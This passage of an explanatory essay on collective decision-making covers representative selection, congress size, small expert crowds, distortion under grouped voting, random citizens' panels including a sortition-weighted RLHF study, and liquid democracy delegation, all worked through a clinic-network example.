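All of the improvement comes from groups choosing their representatives well. Representatives picked at random from their groups would average 49.5% accuracy, like everyone else. If groups recognised their best member one time in ten and otherwise picked at random, the average would be 52.8%. That is enough for 20,000 representatives to reach the right answer reliably, but a panel of 21 would be right only about 60% of the time.

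Larger groups produce better representatives but fewer of them. One might expect the best group size to grow with the population, because a large country can afford to be choosy and still have plenty of representatives. Magdon-Ismail and Xia proved that it does not, if the cost of voting is the same however many representatives there are. Let μ be the average competence of a representative from a group of K voters. With n voters there are n/K representatives, and apart from a slowly changing factor the probability of a wrong decision is

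(4μ(1 − μ))<sup>n/(2K)</sup>.

The population n only multiplies the exponent, so the same group size K is best for all large populations. In the example above, the best K is six, and five is almost as good. Doubling an already large group improves its representative only slightly, but it halves the number of representatives and therefore halves the exponent. The conclusion holds even if competence can be as high as 1.

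Using the exact optimal number of representatives may bring little gain. Magdon-Ismail and Xia consider an electorate of 235 million voters whose chances of being right are spread evenly between 45% and 52%. Direct voting would almost certainly give the wrong answer, while 435 ideally chosen representatives, the number in the US House, would be right about 80% of the time. Twice as many would be right 88% of the time, and five times as many would almost certainly be right. The tens of millions of representatives implied by groups of about five would therefore be unnecessary.

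Costs change the answer much more. Suppose that the benefit of a right decision grows with the population and that each additional representative costs something. The probability of error falls exponentially as representatives are added, so after a modest number, another one adds more cost than benefit. The best number of representatives grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the population. If their competence stays at 80%, for example, each additional representative cuts the chance of error by about a fifth, and a population a thousand times larger justifies only about 31 more representatives. If larger populations can find representatives whose competence approaches 100% quickly enough, a fixed number is enough for a population of any size.

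If each group chooses one representative to vote on several issues, there may be no way to make the assembly reliable on all of them. Suppose half of the voters are right two thirds of the time on medicine and one third of the time on budgets, and the other half are the reverse. Each voter's two probabilities of being right add up to 1, so no choice of representatives can put their average above one half on both issues. The clinics could avoid this by choosing different people for different questions, as liquid democracy allows.

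### How large a congress should be

Choosing one representative from each small group can leave out good judges, since a group of five may contain two excellent ones but can send only one. Revel and colleagues remove this limitation by assuming that a population can identify its k most competent members and put them all in a congress. This is the best case for a small congress, and they expected that it might justify having one.

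If people's competences are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the most accurate congress contains between about 17% and 50% of the population, and simulations suggest about a quarter. It is this large even though the best members of a large population are almost never wrong. If nobody is right more than 90% of the time, a congress should admit at least everyone who is right more than 75% of the time, because two such people have combined odds of at least 9 to 1, the same as one person who is right 90% of the time.

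Again, choosing the optimal size adds little accuracy. Among 101 people with evenly spaced competences, the five best would already be right about 99.98% of the time. The theorem's optimum is about 25 rather than five because the larger congress reduces the tiny probability of error that remains. The theorem also leaves out pay and meeting time, as Revel and colleagues acknowledge.

Real legislatures are far smaller than the theorem's optimum. Across 240 of them, Revel and colleagues found that size grows roughly as the population to the power 0.36, close to a cube root. They then asked when such a small body still beats a vote of the whole population. If the average person is right no more often than a coin flip, any congress whose members are right more often than that wins easily. If the average is above one half by a fixed margin, a large population and a congress of this size are both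 almost always right. Between these cases, the range in which the smaller group wins is narrow. Among a million people with widely spread competence, the single best person beats the full vote only if average competence is within about a quarter of a percentage point of one half.

These theorems compare groups of independent voters. If shared evidence limits a crowd's accuracy to 62.5%, a few people with better evidence can be more accurate, however large the crowd is.

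### Averaging a few good judges

For numerical estimates, such as how many hours of downtime a system will have, groups can take an average instead of a vote. Suppose that each judge's errors average zero and have the same variance, and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The average of k judges' estimates then has the variance of one judge multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. Averaging leaves the shared part, ρ, unchanged and divides the rest by k. Five judges remove 80% of the variance that averaging can remove, and fifty remove 98%. After the first few judges, finding better ones may help more than adding more.

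In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick ranked judges by past accuracy, averaged the estimates of the top few, and compared the result with the average of everyone and with the estimate of the top-ranked judge. They used 40 laboratory data sets, with nearly 1,400 people and 31,700 estimates of temperatures, distances, prices and similar quantities. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. The average of the top three to six judges was consistently more accurate than the top-ranked judge and at least as accurate as the average of everyone.

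The forecasts show why relying on one top forecaster is risky. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. For the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation. Relying on a small crowd is less risky, because people need only identify several of the better judges. Mannes and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people can often do this, even though they are poor at finding the single best one.

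People also underrate averaging. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five forecasters of film attendance, whose typical errors ranged from 10 to 50 people, and asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be. Sixty-seven answered 30, the mean of the individual errors. The average forecast's error would be lower than that whenever some forecasts were too high and others too low.

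Choosing the better judges in advance is harder than finding them afterwards. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, studied this problem in fantasy soccer, where players called managers pick real footballers and earn points based on how those footballers perform. Each week a manager names one footballer as captain, whose points count double. They treated this choice as a vote. They used earlier seasons to predict the skill of 61,635 managers, then followed the managers' choices through the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season.

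| Whose choice of captain to follow | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One manager at random | 212 |
| One of the top 100 at random | 277 |
| Most popular choice of all 61,635 | about 280 |
| One of the top 10 at random | 302 |
| Most popular choice of a top-ranked crowd of up to 10,000 | more than 300 |

The skilled crowds also beat most of their own members, since 93% of the top 10,000 managers failed to reach 300 points individually. The prediction used to form these crowds was crude, relying only on years of play and past ranking and explaining about a fifth of the differences between managers' scores. More elaborate weighting of the votes improved the results only slightly. But the test covers a single season, and managers could name only captains from their own teams, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other decisions.

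Goldstein and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the best manager is right 80% of the time and each further manager's advantage over a coin flip is 2% smaller than the last. Every manager is better than a coin flip, but the most accurate crowd has only 61 members, the last of whom are right about 59% of the time. The majority of that crowd is almost always right, while the majority of a crowd of 10,000 is right only about 62% of the time, because thousands of near-random votes outweigh the informed ones.

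### Groups that meet both easy and hard questions

Small groups can beat large ones even when nobody can tell who is skilled. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos studied groups that decide by majority on a mix of easy and misleadingly hard questions. Larger groups do better on the easy questions, which most experts get right, and worse on the hard ones, which most get wrong. A small group differs more from the wider population of experts, so it may get a hard question right by chance.

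Slides by Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, give estimates of individual experts' accuracy in four fields. Experts were right on 88% of easy questions and 34% of hard ones in election forecasting, 81% and 41% in medicine, 86% and 43% in economics, and 86% and 38% in general knowledge. The next table uses the economics figures and assumes that 60% of questions are easy.

| Group size | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
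|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 43% | 69% |
| 5 | 98% | 37% | 73% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 8% | 63% |

Enlarging a group from five members to 101 raises its accuracy by two points on easy questions and lowers it by 29 on hard ones. Galesic and colleagues show that moderately sized groups do best when individuals' accuracy is further above 50% on easy questions than below it on hard ones, provided individuals are better than chance overall. All four fields meet this condition. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best size at around five to seven, while she recommends teams of five to nine in her slides.

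This result is consistent with Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem that larger groups are more reliable, because the two start from different assumptions. The theorem assumes that mildly misleading questions are no more common than mildly helpful ones. In the economics example, each expert's chance of being right is seven percentage points below one half on 40% of questions and seven points above it on none. A large group will almost certainly get those misleading questions wrong. The small group's advantage in accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If 90% are easy, a group of nine is right about 93% of the time and a group of 101 about 91%, so the case for the small group rests mostly on its lower cost.

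### When deference fails

Experts are useful only if others can identify them, and a good record is weaker evidence of expertise than it seems. Suppose all 101 staff have a competence of 55% and each has made 20 past purchasing decisions. There is about an 85% chance that at least one of them has been right 16 or more times, and the network might appoint that person believing their competence is 80%. A longer record would help, but few clinics buy enough records systems to produce one, and sometimes nobody ever learns which choice was right. Organisations then rely on other signs, such as confidence or talkativeness, which Mannes and colleagues list among the cues that mislead people. Qualifications can mislead too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, excluding people without a university education might remove voters who are just as competent as the rest.

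If skill is uncertain, the network has reason to appoint several experts instead of one, or to give the apparent experts extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Either approach is safest when the experts have used different sources. Five specialists who trained under the same vendor may all share one opinion, and less skilled colleagues who have used other systems can then add more than a sixth specialist would. A crowd does not automatically do better, since its members may all have read the same news story.

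Deference can also fail because the question has no right answer, or because people are answering different questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain calls for a preference, while asking whether membership is better for the country calls for a judgement that could be mistaken. The ballot question was what the country "should" do, which could mean either. Galesic told the Santa Fe Institute that her results are no reason to abandon referendums and national elections, because people often want different things.

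## How far group winners and small panels depart from a full count

If the clinics are choosing a screen layout, the best method is the one that comes closest to what all 101 staff want. Counting clinics instead of staff can give a result far from that. Suppose Clinics 1, 2 and 3 vote for layout A by 11–10, 11–9 and 11–9, while Clinics 4 and 5 each reject it by 16–4. Layout A wins three of the five clinics with 41 of the 101 votes.

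A could win with even less support. It needs only 11 votes in each of three clinics, or 33 in total, and none in the other two. With many large groups, the minimum approaches a quarter of the vote, because A needs just over half the voters in just over half the groups. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point to two reversals in US presidential elections. George W. Bush won in 2000 although Al Gore had more votes, and Donald Trump won in 2016 with 46.1% of the vote to Hillary Clinton's 48.2%.

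Reversals can be fairly common. If every voter tossed a coin, counting the winners of many equal-sized groups would give a different result from the pooled count about one time in five. Most of those cases would be near-ties, though, so the frequency of reversals is a poor measure of the harm they do.

### Measuring the loss

Distortion measures the cost. In the model that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use, each of n voters divides one unit of value among m options, and v<sub>ij</sub> is the value that voter i gives to option j. The social welfare of an option, SW(j), is the sum of v<sub>ij</sub> over all voters. Then

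distortion = the largest possible value of SW(best option) / SW(winner),

where "possible" covers every way in which voters might value the options. For two-stage voting it also covers every way of dividing the voters into a given number of groups.

In the layout example, suppose A's 41 supporters barely prefer it and value it at 1/2 each, while the other 60 staff give all their value to B. A is then worth 20.5 and B 80.5, about four times as much. But if A's supporters care only about A and the other 60 barely prefer B, A is worth 71 and B only 30. In that case, the clinic count picks the better layout and the pooled count picks the worse one. Both counts ignore strength of feeling, so distortion includes the loss from ignoring it as well as the loss from grouping.

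In range voting, voters report how much they value each option, and the option with the highest total wins. With one pool of honest voters, it always finds the best option, so its distortion is 1. If the same voters are split into groups, any loss therefore comes from the grouping. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with seven voters.

| Group | Voters | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Group's winner |
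|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | c |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | a |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | b |
| All | 7 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | |

If each group's vote is weighted by its size, c wins with 3 against 2 and 2. Yet a is worth about 2.8 times as much as c to the seven voters. Group 1 preferred c by a tenth of a unit, and its report didn't show how close the choice was.

### What a group's report leaves out

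Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that, with k equal groups and m options, the worst-case distortion is 1 + mk/2 for range voting and 1 + 3m²k/4 for plurality. Their worst cases need more options than groups. With five groups and six options, the worst-case distortion is 16 for range voting and 136 for plurality.

In the range-voting case, everyone in the first group is almost indifferent, with a value of about 1/m for each option, but slightly prefers a. Everyone in the second group cares only about b. Each remaining group has a favourite of its own, worth just over 1/2 to each member, and gives b just under 1/2. All k groups then report different winners, and the tie-break chooses a. Summed over one member from each group, a is worth 1/m and b is worth 1/m + k/2, which gives the ratio 1 + mk/2. The reports hardly reflect b, even though nearly everyone likes it second-best. Even if b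 wins no group, the distortion can still reach 1 + m(k − 1)/2.

Plurality adds a second loss inside each group. Voters in the first group can split evenly among all m options, so that a wins the group with only 1/m of its votes, all from indifferent voters. This divides a's worth by m again, which produces the m².

With two options, the winner needs a majority of the groups instead of just one. The loss therefore cannot keep growing with the number of groups, and the worst cases are much smaller.

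| Rule, two options | One pool | Five equal groups | Very many equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 1 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Plurality | 3 | 5.7 | 7 |

In *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2023) proved a limit on every rule that combines the group winners without using chance. If a unanimous group always gets its favourite, no such rule can bring the worst case below the order of km, or km² if voters submit only rankings. The group winners do not carry the information that the second stage would need to do better.

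Lotteries can have lower worst-case distortion. One type of rule picks a voter at random and adopts that person's favourite, or sometimes a lower choice, with fixed probabilities for each rank. Groups can run such a rule without changing any option's chance of winning. Each group draws one of its members at random, and a second draw picks a group with probability proportional to its size, so every voter is equally likely to be chosen. The best rules of this type have a distortion of about √m, apart from a logarithmic factor, however many groups there are. Few electorates would accept such a lottery for a single important decision, and the worst-case advantage did not carry over when Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris tested it on real preferences.

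### Losses in real ratings

Both papers used the Jester dataset, in which about 70,000 people rated jokes. They took the eight jokes with the most ratings as options, drew 100 people at a time and divided them into groups at random. In the first paper, the average distortion of plurality was 3.71% higher with five groups than with one pool, and 6.44% higher with 25. The second paper used groups of equal size and found even smaller effects. With five groups, distortion rose from 1 to 1.018 for range voting and from 1.049 to 1.064 for plurality. Distortion under the lottery rules did not change with the number of groups, but it was between 1.13 and 1.17, higher than under the ordinary rules they were meant to improve on.

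Random grouping is a lenient test because it makes each group resemble the whole population, whereas people in real states and clinics resemble one another. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also tried 100 random groupings for each set of voters and kept the worst. The average distortion of plurality then rose to 4.81 with five groups, from 1.05 with all voters in one pool. The choice of boundaries can therefore affect the loss far more than grouping by itself does.

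A well-meaning organiser could use the same power to reduce the loss, but could not always eliminate it. Under plurality, voters can always be divided into equal groups so that the winner of the pooled count is elected, and a computer can find such a division quickly. Under range voting, some populations have no equal division that elects the best option. Deciding whether a given population has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

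### Weights for groups of different sizes

Two-stage voting needs weights when groups differ in size, because one vote per group favours people in small groups. But weights proportional to size favour people in large groups if everyone votes independently. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, showed why in 1946 and proposed weights proportional to the square root of a group's size.

Penrose wanted every person to have the same chance of deciding the final result. To do so, a person must decide their group's vote, and that group's vote must decide the whole. Suppose everyone votes as if tossing a fair coin. In a group of n people, where n is odd, one person's vote decides the group's result if the other n − 1 people split evenly. The probability of this is

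C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2<sup>n−1</sup> ≈ √(2/(πn)).

If members vote independently and are equally likely to choose either option, one member's chance of deciding the group's result is about 17.6% in a clinic of 21 and about half that in a group four times as large. To give its members an equal say, the larger group needs twice the chance of deciding the final result. If there are many groups and none dominates, a group's chance is roughly proportional to its weight, so weights should be proportional to the square root of group size. A group of 100 would get twice the weight of a group of 25 instead of four times. With only a few groups, power can be out of proportion to weight. If three groups have weights of 4, 4 and 1, any two of them form a majority, so all three are equally powerful.

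The square-root rule depends on treating votes as coin tosses. Suppose instead that all members of a group have the same probability of voting yes, and that this probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that the other n − 1 members split evenly is then exactly 1/n, or 4.8% in a clinic of 21. Under this assumption, Penrose's argument gives weights proportional to n.

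In *On the Weights of Nations* (2006), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson argued that a group's weight should depend on how alike its members are as well as on its size. They looked for the weights that maximise the total benefit people get from decisions. If everyone has equally strong preferences, a group's best weight is proportional to the expected margin of the vote within it, which two-stage voting discards. Among 100 people who vote independently the expected margin is about 8 votes, and among 25 it is about 4, which gives Penrose's ratio of two to one. If the members of each group always agree, the margins are 100 and 25, so weights should be proportional to size. A united group of 25 should outweigh a group of 100 independent voters by about three to one.

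The square-root rule changes nothing for the clinics because their sizes are almost equal. But if past votes had looked like the vote on layouts, Barberà and Jackson's approach would give the five clinics weights of 1, 2, 2, 12 and 12, and B would win by 24 to 5. Staff in Clinic 2 might fairly object to having a sixth of the weight of Clinic 4, which employs the same number of people. A clinic would also gain weight by looking united, so staff might hide their disagreements.

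Weights can let one group decide alone, in which case two-stage voting becomes deference to that group. Suppose Clinic 1 chooses between layouts A and B for the whole network by range voting. Its 21 staff are nearly indifferent but lean towards A, while the network's other 80 staff care only about B. Clinic 1 picks A, although B is worth 8.6 times as much to the network. In general, when s of n people choose among m options, the best option can be worth up to 1 + m(n/s − 1) times as much as the one they choose.

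### An appointed panel and a panel drawn by lot

Appointing Clinic 1 is risky because its members' tastes may differ from everyone else's in a way nobody has checked. Drawing 21 people by lot reduces that risk, and Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) calculated by how much in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*. In their model, people and options are points in a space, and an option is worse for a person the farther away it is. A panel of k members picks the option with the lowest total distance to its own members. Distortion is the total distance from the whole population to the panel's choice, averaged over random draws of the panel, divided by the total distance to the best option. Because this is a ratio of distances, it cannot be compared directly with the ratios of value above.

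An appointed panel can have a distortion close to 5. Suppose a population of n people includes a panel of k, and everyone is 2 units from everyone else, so the organisers have no reason to prefer one panel to another. Panel members are 3 units from option B and slightly closer to option A. Everyone else is 1 unit from B and nearly 5 from A. The panel picks A, whose total distance from the population is close to 5n − 2k, while B's is n + 2k. The distortion is the ratio of these totals, which approaches 5 when the panel is small compared with the population. It is about 3.2 for a panel of 21 in a population of 101.

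If each of n people has the same chance, k/n, of a seat on a panel of k, the average distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n, or about 2.6 for a panel of 21 drawn from 101 people. The proof needs little more than the triangle inequality, the rule that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Let o be the best option for the whole group and c the panel's choice.

1. The panel chose c, so its members' total distance to c is no greater than their total distance to o. Call the latter D.
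2. For anyone outside the panel, the distance to c is at most their distance to o plus the distance between o and c.
3. For any panel member, the distance between o and c is at most the member's distance to o plus the member's distance to c. Averaged over the panel, and using step 1, this is at most 2D/k.
4. There are n − k people outside the panel. The population's total distance to c is therefore at most its total distance to o plus 2D(n − k)/k.
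5. Since everyone has a k/n chance of a seat, D is on average k/n times the population's total distance to o. The extra cost is then at most 2(n − k)/n times that total, and 1 + 2(n − k)/n equals 3 − 2k/n.

The last step of the argument fails for an appointed panel, because its members may all be near o, or all far from it, and no averaging over draws corrects for this. Caragiannis and colleagues note that an appointed panel would need at least a quarter of the population just to match the guarantee for one person picked at random.

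### How large a random panel needs to be

The bound of 3 is exact only when options vastly outnumber people, because its worst case includes a separate option for every possible panel. Distortion can be much lower when the number of options, m, is limited and the panel is drawn uniformly, so that every set of k people is equally likely. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that a panel of the order of ε<sup>−2</sup> ln(m/ε) people then keeps the average distortion within 1 + ε, however large the population. The chance that the panel prefers a given bad option to the best one falls exponentially as the panel grows, and the logarithm accounts for the number of options the panel might wrongly prefer. As in Qiu's model, which samples issues as well as people, halving ε requires a sample about four times as large, while a tenfold increase in options adds only a modest number of people.

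Because the constants in the proof are large, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% with ten options takes about 12,000 people, more than any citizens' assembly could seat. That guarantee covers even the worst possible population. In tests by Caragiannis and colleagues on survey data from 2,498 people in Austria and 32,561 in the United States, average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew to 40 members. The surveys recorded traits such as sex, education and marital status, and the tests treated people with similar traits as having similar preferences. If people with the same traits often disagree, the tests overstate how well small panels perform.

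*Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) gives sharper figures for yes/no questions. A committee decides any number of issues by simple majority, and each issue decided against a voter's wishes counts as one loss. One random person can almost double the total losses compared with a vote of everyone. Three people can raise them by at most 31.6%. The worst case for three is a minority of about 23%, which is large enough to win two of the three seats fairly often and small enough that its wins go against a large majority. For a committee of k people, total losses are at most 1 + 3.64/√k times the minimum. This bound is loose too. For 21 people drawn from a large population, it allows an excess of 79%, while a direct calculation of the worst case gives about 9%.

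The excess falls as 1/√k because the hardest cases are close votes, and the closer the vote, the larger the committee needed to call it correctly. If consulting each member has a fixed cost, Meir and colleagues find that the best committee size grows as n<sup>2/3</sup>, so a population 1,000 times larger justifies a committee 100 times larger. This is much faster than the logarithmic growth in Magdon-Ismail and Xia's model, and faster than real legislatures grow.

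Giving committee members extra votes according to how many people they resemble can help or hurt. On a single issue, a weighted committee errs only if the majority side has no seat, and weighting cuts the worst-case excess for three members from 31.6% to 3.7%. With many issues, a weighted committee's excess can be at least 12.5%, however large the committee is. This can happen because a small bloc of identical voters may be closer to most people than those people are to one another. If one member of the bloc gets a seat, that member collects nearly all the weight and decides every issue. Meir and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over many issues, an unweighted random committee is as good as any other in a broad family of methods that choose and weight members by how similar voters are.

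These results require a lottery that mixes people as well as giving everyone an equal chance of a seat. Suppose a population consists of two equal camps and the organisers toss a coin to seat one entire camp. Everyone has a 50% chance of a seat and half the population is on the panel, yet Caragiannis and colleagues show that the average distortion can be close to 2. Picking one clinic by lot would have a similar problem.

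All these panels choose from a fixed list, whereas a budget can be divided in infinitely many ways. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, study panels that divide money among m projects. They call a panel representative of a trait if its distribution of that trait is close to the population's. They measure closeness by the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. A panel of the order of (m/ε²) log(1/ε) people then chooses a budget whose average disutility to the population, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the minimum. Any method needs at least the order of m/ε² people.

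Brustle and colleagues also question the assumption that a panel finds the best option for its own members, since panels run out of time and members may argue strategically. In their budget model, if a panel's choice is within a constant factor of the best option for its members, it is within the same factor of the best option for the population, with only ε added by sampling.

### Unlucky draws

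Even when the average over random panels is low, a single panel can choose very badly. Suppose 21 of the 101 staff are located exactly at layout A, the other 80 are at layout B, and the two points are one unit apart. If the lottery selects those 21, they pick A, and the total distance is 80 instead of 21, a ratio of about 3.8. With 100 seats in a population of a million, the equivalent ratio is 9,999. This outcome is unlikely for the clinics, because a panel of 21 picks A only if it includes at least 11 of A's supporters, which happens about once in 4,000 draws. But a country that convenes one assembly on one contested question gets only one draw, so it cannot rely on the average.

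Ebadian and Micha's Fair Greedy Capture algorithm prevents the worst of these panels by spreading out the seats. It requires everyone's position in the space and works as follows.

1. Grow a ball around every person at the same speed until some ball contains n/k people, rounded up.
2. Give a seat to one of those people at random, and set all of them aside.
3. Continue with the remaining people until fewer than n/k are left.
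4. Give a seat to at most one of these, each with a chance of one in n/k (again rounded up), and fill any empty seats at random from people who have none.

Everyone still has a k/n chance of a seat. With 101 staff and 21 seats, each ball captures five people. A's 21 supporters fill four balls and B's 80 supporters fill sixteen, leaving one person over. A's side therefore gets four or five seats and can never reach the eleven needed for a majority.

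Caragiannis and colleagues proved that no panel the algorithm can produce has a distortion above 127, provided it has at least three members. With one or two members, the worst possible distortion grows with the population. A distortion of 127 would be disastrous in practice, but the theorem is useful because the limit does not depend on population size. In tests on survey data, Fair Greedy Capture had a lower average distortion than uniform draws, and it produced far fewer very bad panels once the panels were reasonably large. In the American data, about 8.3% of people had identical traits, and uniform draws sometimes selected too few of them.

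The algorithm's weakness is its need for positions. Organisers can look up ages and addresses, but they seldom know what people think about the question, and people might misreport it. For this reason Brustle and colleagues stay with uniform draws and calculate how rare bad panels are. Suppose the panel must choose a site for a public building, and let d be the average distance from people's preferred sites to the best one. The panel's choice lies within T × d of the best site with probability at least 1 − δ if the panel has

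k = 2 log(1/δ) / log(T²/(4(T − 1)))

members, for any T above 2. A panel of 33 comes within 4d at least 99% of the time. Brustle and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether twelve people, the size of a jury, are enough. By this formula, twelve come within 4d at least 82% of the time.

### Who accepts the invitation

The theorems on random panels assume that everyone picked by the lottery takes part, but in practice most people decline. Fewer than 6% of the letters sent for Climate Assembly UK produced a volunteer. Brustle and colleagues describe two separate lines of research on sortition. One, which includes their own, studies panels drawn directly from the whole population. The other starts from the people who agreed to take part and uses quotas to correct the panel's makeup.

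A larger panel does not correct for unequal acceptance rates, and it can make the minority's choice more likely to win. Suppose 40% of a population prefers A and the rest prefer B, and A's supporters accept invitations 10% of the time while B's supporters accept 5% of the time. A's supporters then make up 57% of the volunteers. A panel of 21 drawn from the volunteers picks A about 75% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so about 93% of the time. If both groups accepted at the same rate, the larger panel would be more likely to pick B, the majority's choice.

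Quotas work if the traits they cover explain why the two sides accept at different rates. If A appeals to older people, who also have more free time, a quota for age removes much of the bias. If people accept because they feel strongly about A, quotas for age, sex or education won't correct the bias. Organisers could ask volunteers for their opinions and set quotas for those, but they would need a reliable survey of the population to set the targets, and volunteers would have a reason to lie. Raising the acceptance rate is more dependable because it leaves less room for the two sides to differ.

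The effect of quotas is hard to measure with real assemblies, because nobody knows what the whole population would have decided after the same discussion. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested it in a setting where they could repeat the decision with different participants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust language models using people's choices between pairs of answers, and the raters are often a convenience sample. From 1,394 raters in a public dataset, Sana and colleagues drew a panel of 145 that matched US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They trained one copy of a model on the panel's choices and another on everyone's. An automated judge then compared the two models' answers against 75 principles from a separate exercise with about 1,000 broadly representative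 Americans. It chose the panel's model 61.8% of the time, although the panel had supplied a tenth of the data.

Representativeness may not explain most of that gain. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on all the raters' choices, weighted by each rater's chance of a seat on the panel. They proved that this weighting gives the same training target as the average over all possible panels, but the judge preferred the weighted model to the unweighted one 52.0% of the time. If the mix of people were the main cause, the two gains should have been closer. The panel was a single draw, so it may have had unusually helpful raters. Its model was also trained on each of its fewer examples more often, but it still came first when Sana and colleagues retrained it with fewer steps, which makes the repetition a less likely explanation. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so the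 panel resembled Americans more in its recorded traits than in its experience.

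## Letting each participant choose whether to vote or delegate

A lottery or an appointment takes the decision away from most people, whether or not they wanted a say. Proxy voting lets each participant choose whether to vote directly or name someone to vote in their place. Liquid democracy also lets delegates transfer the votes they hold to someone else. The reference group is then whoever casts the votes, and nobody fixes its size or membership in advance.

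### How a vote travels

*Pirates in Wonderland* (2021) traces the main features of liquid democracy to three authors. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed optional delegation in the nineteenth century. In 1969 James Miller added that people should be able to take their votes back and choose different delegates for different issues. Bryan Ford later added onward delegation.

To see how delegated votes are counted, suppose a receptionist in Clinic 4 delegates the records decision to a nurse in Clinic 2, who delegates it to the head of data in Clinic 1.

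1. For each issue, every participant votes or names a delegate.
2. The system follows each delegated vote from person to person until it reaches someone who votes.
3. That person's weight is one plus the number of votes that reached them. The head of data has a weight of three, and the nurse and receptionist have none.
4. The option with the greater total weight wins.

The receptionist may never have heard of the head of data. If the nurse takes her vote back and votes directly, she also casts the receptionist's vote, so her vote has a weight of two and the head of data's has a weight of one.

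If the head of data delegates to the receptionist, the three delegations form a cycle and nobody casts the three votes. LiquidFeedback, the platform that the German Pirate Party adopted in 2010, ignores such cycles. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) notes that many systems would instead prompt the people involved to choose another delegate or vote directly.

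### The case for voluntary delegation

Miller expected home computers to let every voter record a decision on every issue. Green-Armytage recounts that Miller compared the proxy option to shareholder voting in large corporations and expected representatives' voting power to change from day to day. The economist Martin Shubik replied in 1970 that politics might then move too fast for thoughtful people outside the political elite to influence anyone. He suggested holding every referendum twice, at least six weeks apart.

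Green-Armytage bases his own case on the principles that citizens should have a right to vote on collective decisions and a right to delegate their votes and take them back. He defends the right to delegate mainly on grounds of equality, arguing that without it, people who lack the time or education to study an issue cannot cast a vote that reliably reflects their values. He also treats delegation as a way for voters to copy a proxy's choice onto their own ballots, so he sees a ban on it as a restriction on the flow of information about how to vote.

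He measures a voter's loss by the squared distance between their vote and their true position. Suppose a nurse's votes typically miss her position by 3 points on some scale, a loss of 9. A better-informed colleague typically misses his own position by 1 point, but his position is 2 points from hers. If his errors average out to zero, delegating to him gives her an expected loss of 2² + 1² = 5, so she should delegate. In this model the option to delegate can only make votes more accurate, because people use it only when they expect it to help. The model assumes they know how well informed they and their possible delegates are.

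This argument concerns the accuracy of each person's vote. A group can become less accurate even as every vote becomes more accurate, because all the votes one delegate casts share that delegate's mistakes.

### When everyone chooses the same expert

Suppose one of the two records systems is the correct choice, a specialist is right 70% of the time, and the other 100 staff are each right 55% of the time. Any one of these 100 would be more likely to have their vote cast correctly if they delegated it to the specialist. If they all delegate, the group is right 70% of the time, whereas a majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time would be right 84% of the time. The next table shows what happens when only some of the staff delegate to the specialist, or when the same number abstain instead.

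| Staff who give up their vote | Right if they delegate | Right if they abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 86% | 85% |
| 10 | 81% | 84% |
| 20 | 72% | 83% |
| 50 | 70% | 78% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% |

The first few delegations help slightly, because the specialist's judgement is worth about four ordinary votes. By the tenth, delegation does harm. With 50 delegations, the specialist holds 51 votes and decides alone. Abstention never helps in this example, but overusing it does much less damage, because everyone who still votes has equal weight.

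Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, proved that this danger is hard to avoid if people decide independently whom to trust. In their model, people know only some of the others and delegate only to acquaintances who are more competent than they are by at least some margin. A delegation rule is local if each person's choice depends only on who their acquaintances are and which of them are more competent. Kahng and colleagues require that such a rule sometimes beat direct voting by a clear margin, even in large groups, and that any loss compared with direct voting shrink to zero as the group grows.

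No local rule can do both. The simplest example of failure is a star-shaped network, in which everyone knows one central person. That person is right 80% of the time, and the others are right two thirds of the time. Direct voting becomes almost certain to give the right answer as the group grows, but if everybody delegates to the central person, accuracy stays at 80%.

A more cautious local rule also fails, but in a more elaborate network. Any rule that ever beats direct voting must make people delegate in some situation, such as when exactly two of their five acquaintances are better informed. Kahng and colleagues construct a network that puts many people in that situation, all with the same two better-informed acquaintances. The chance that both are wrong does not fall as the group grows. The network also contains many unconnected voters, who always vote directly. Their competence is set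 so that if everyone voted directly, the group would almost certainly choose correctly, but not by a wide margin. When both delegates are wrong, the remaining voters cast too few correct votes for a majority.

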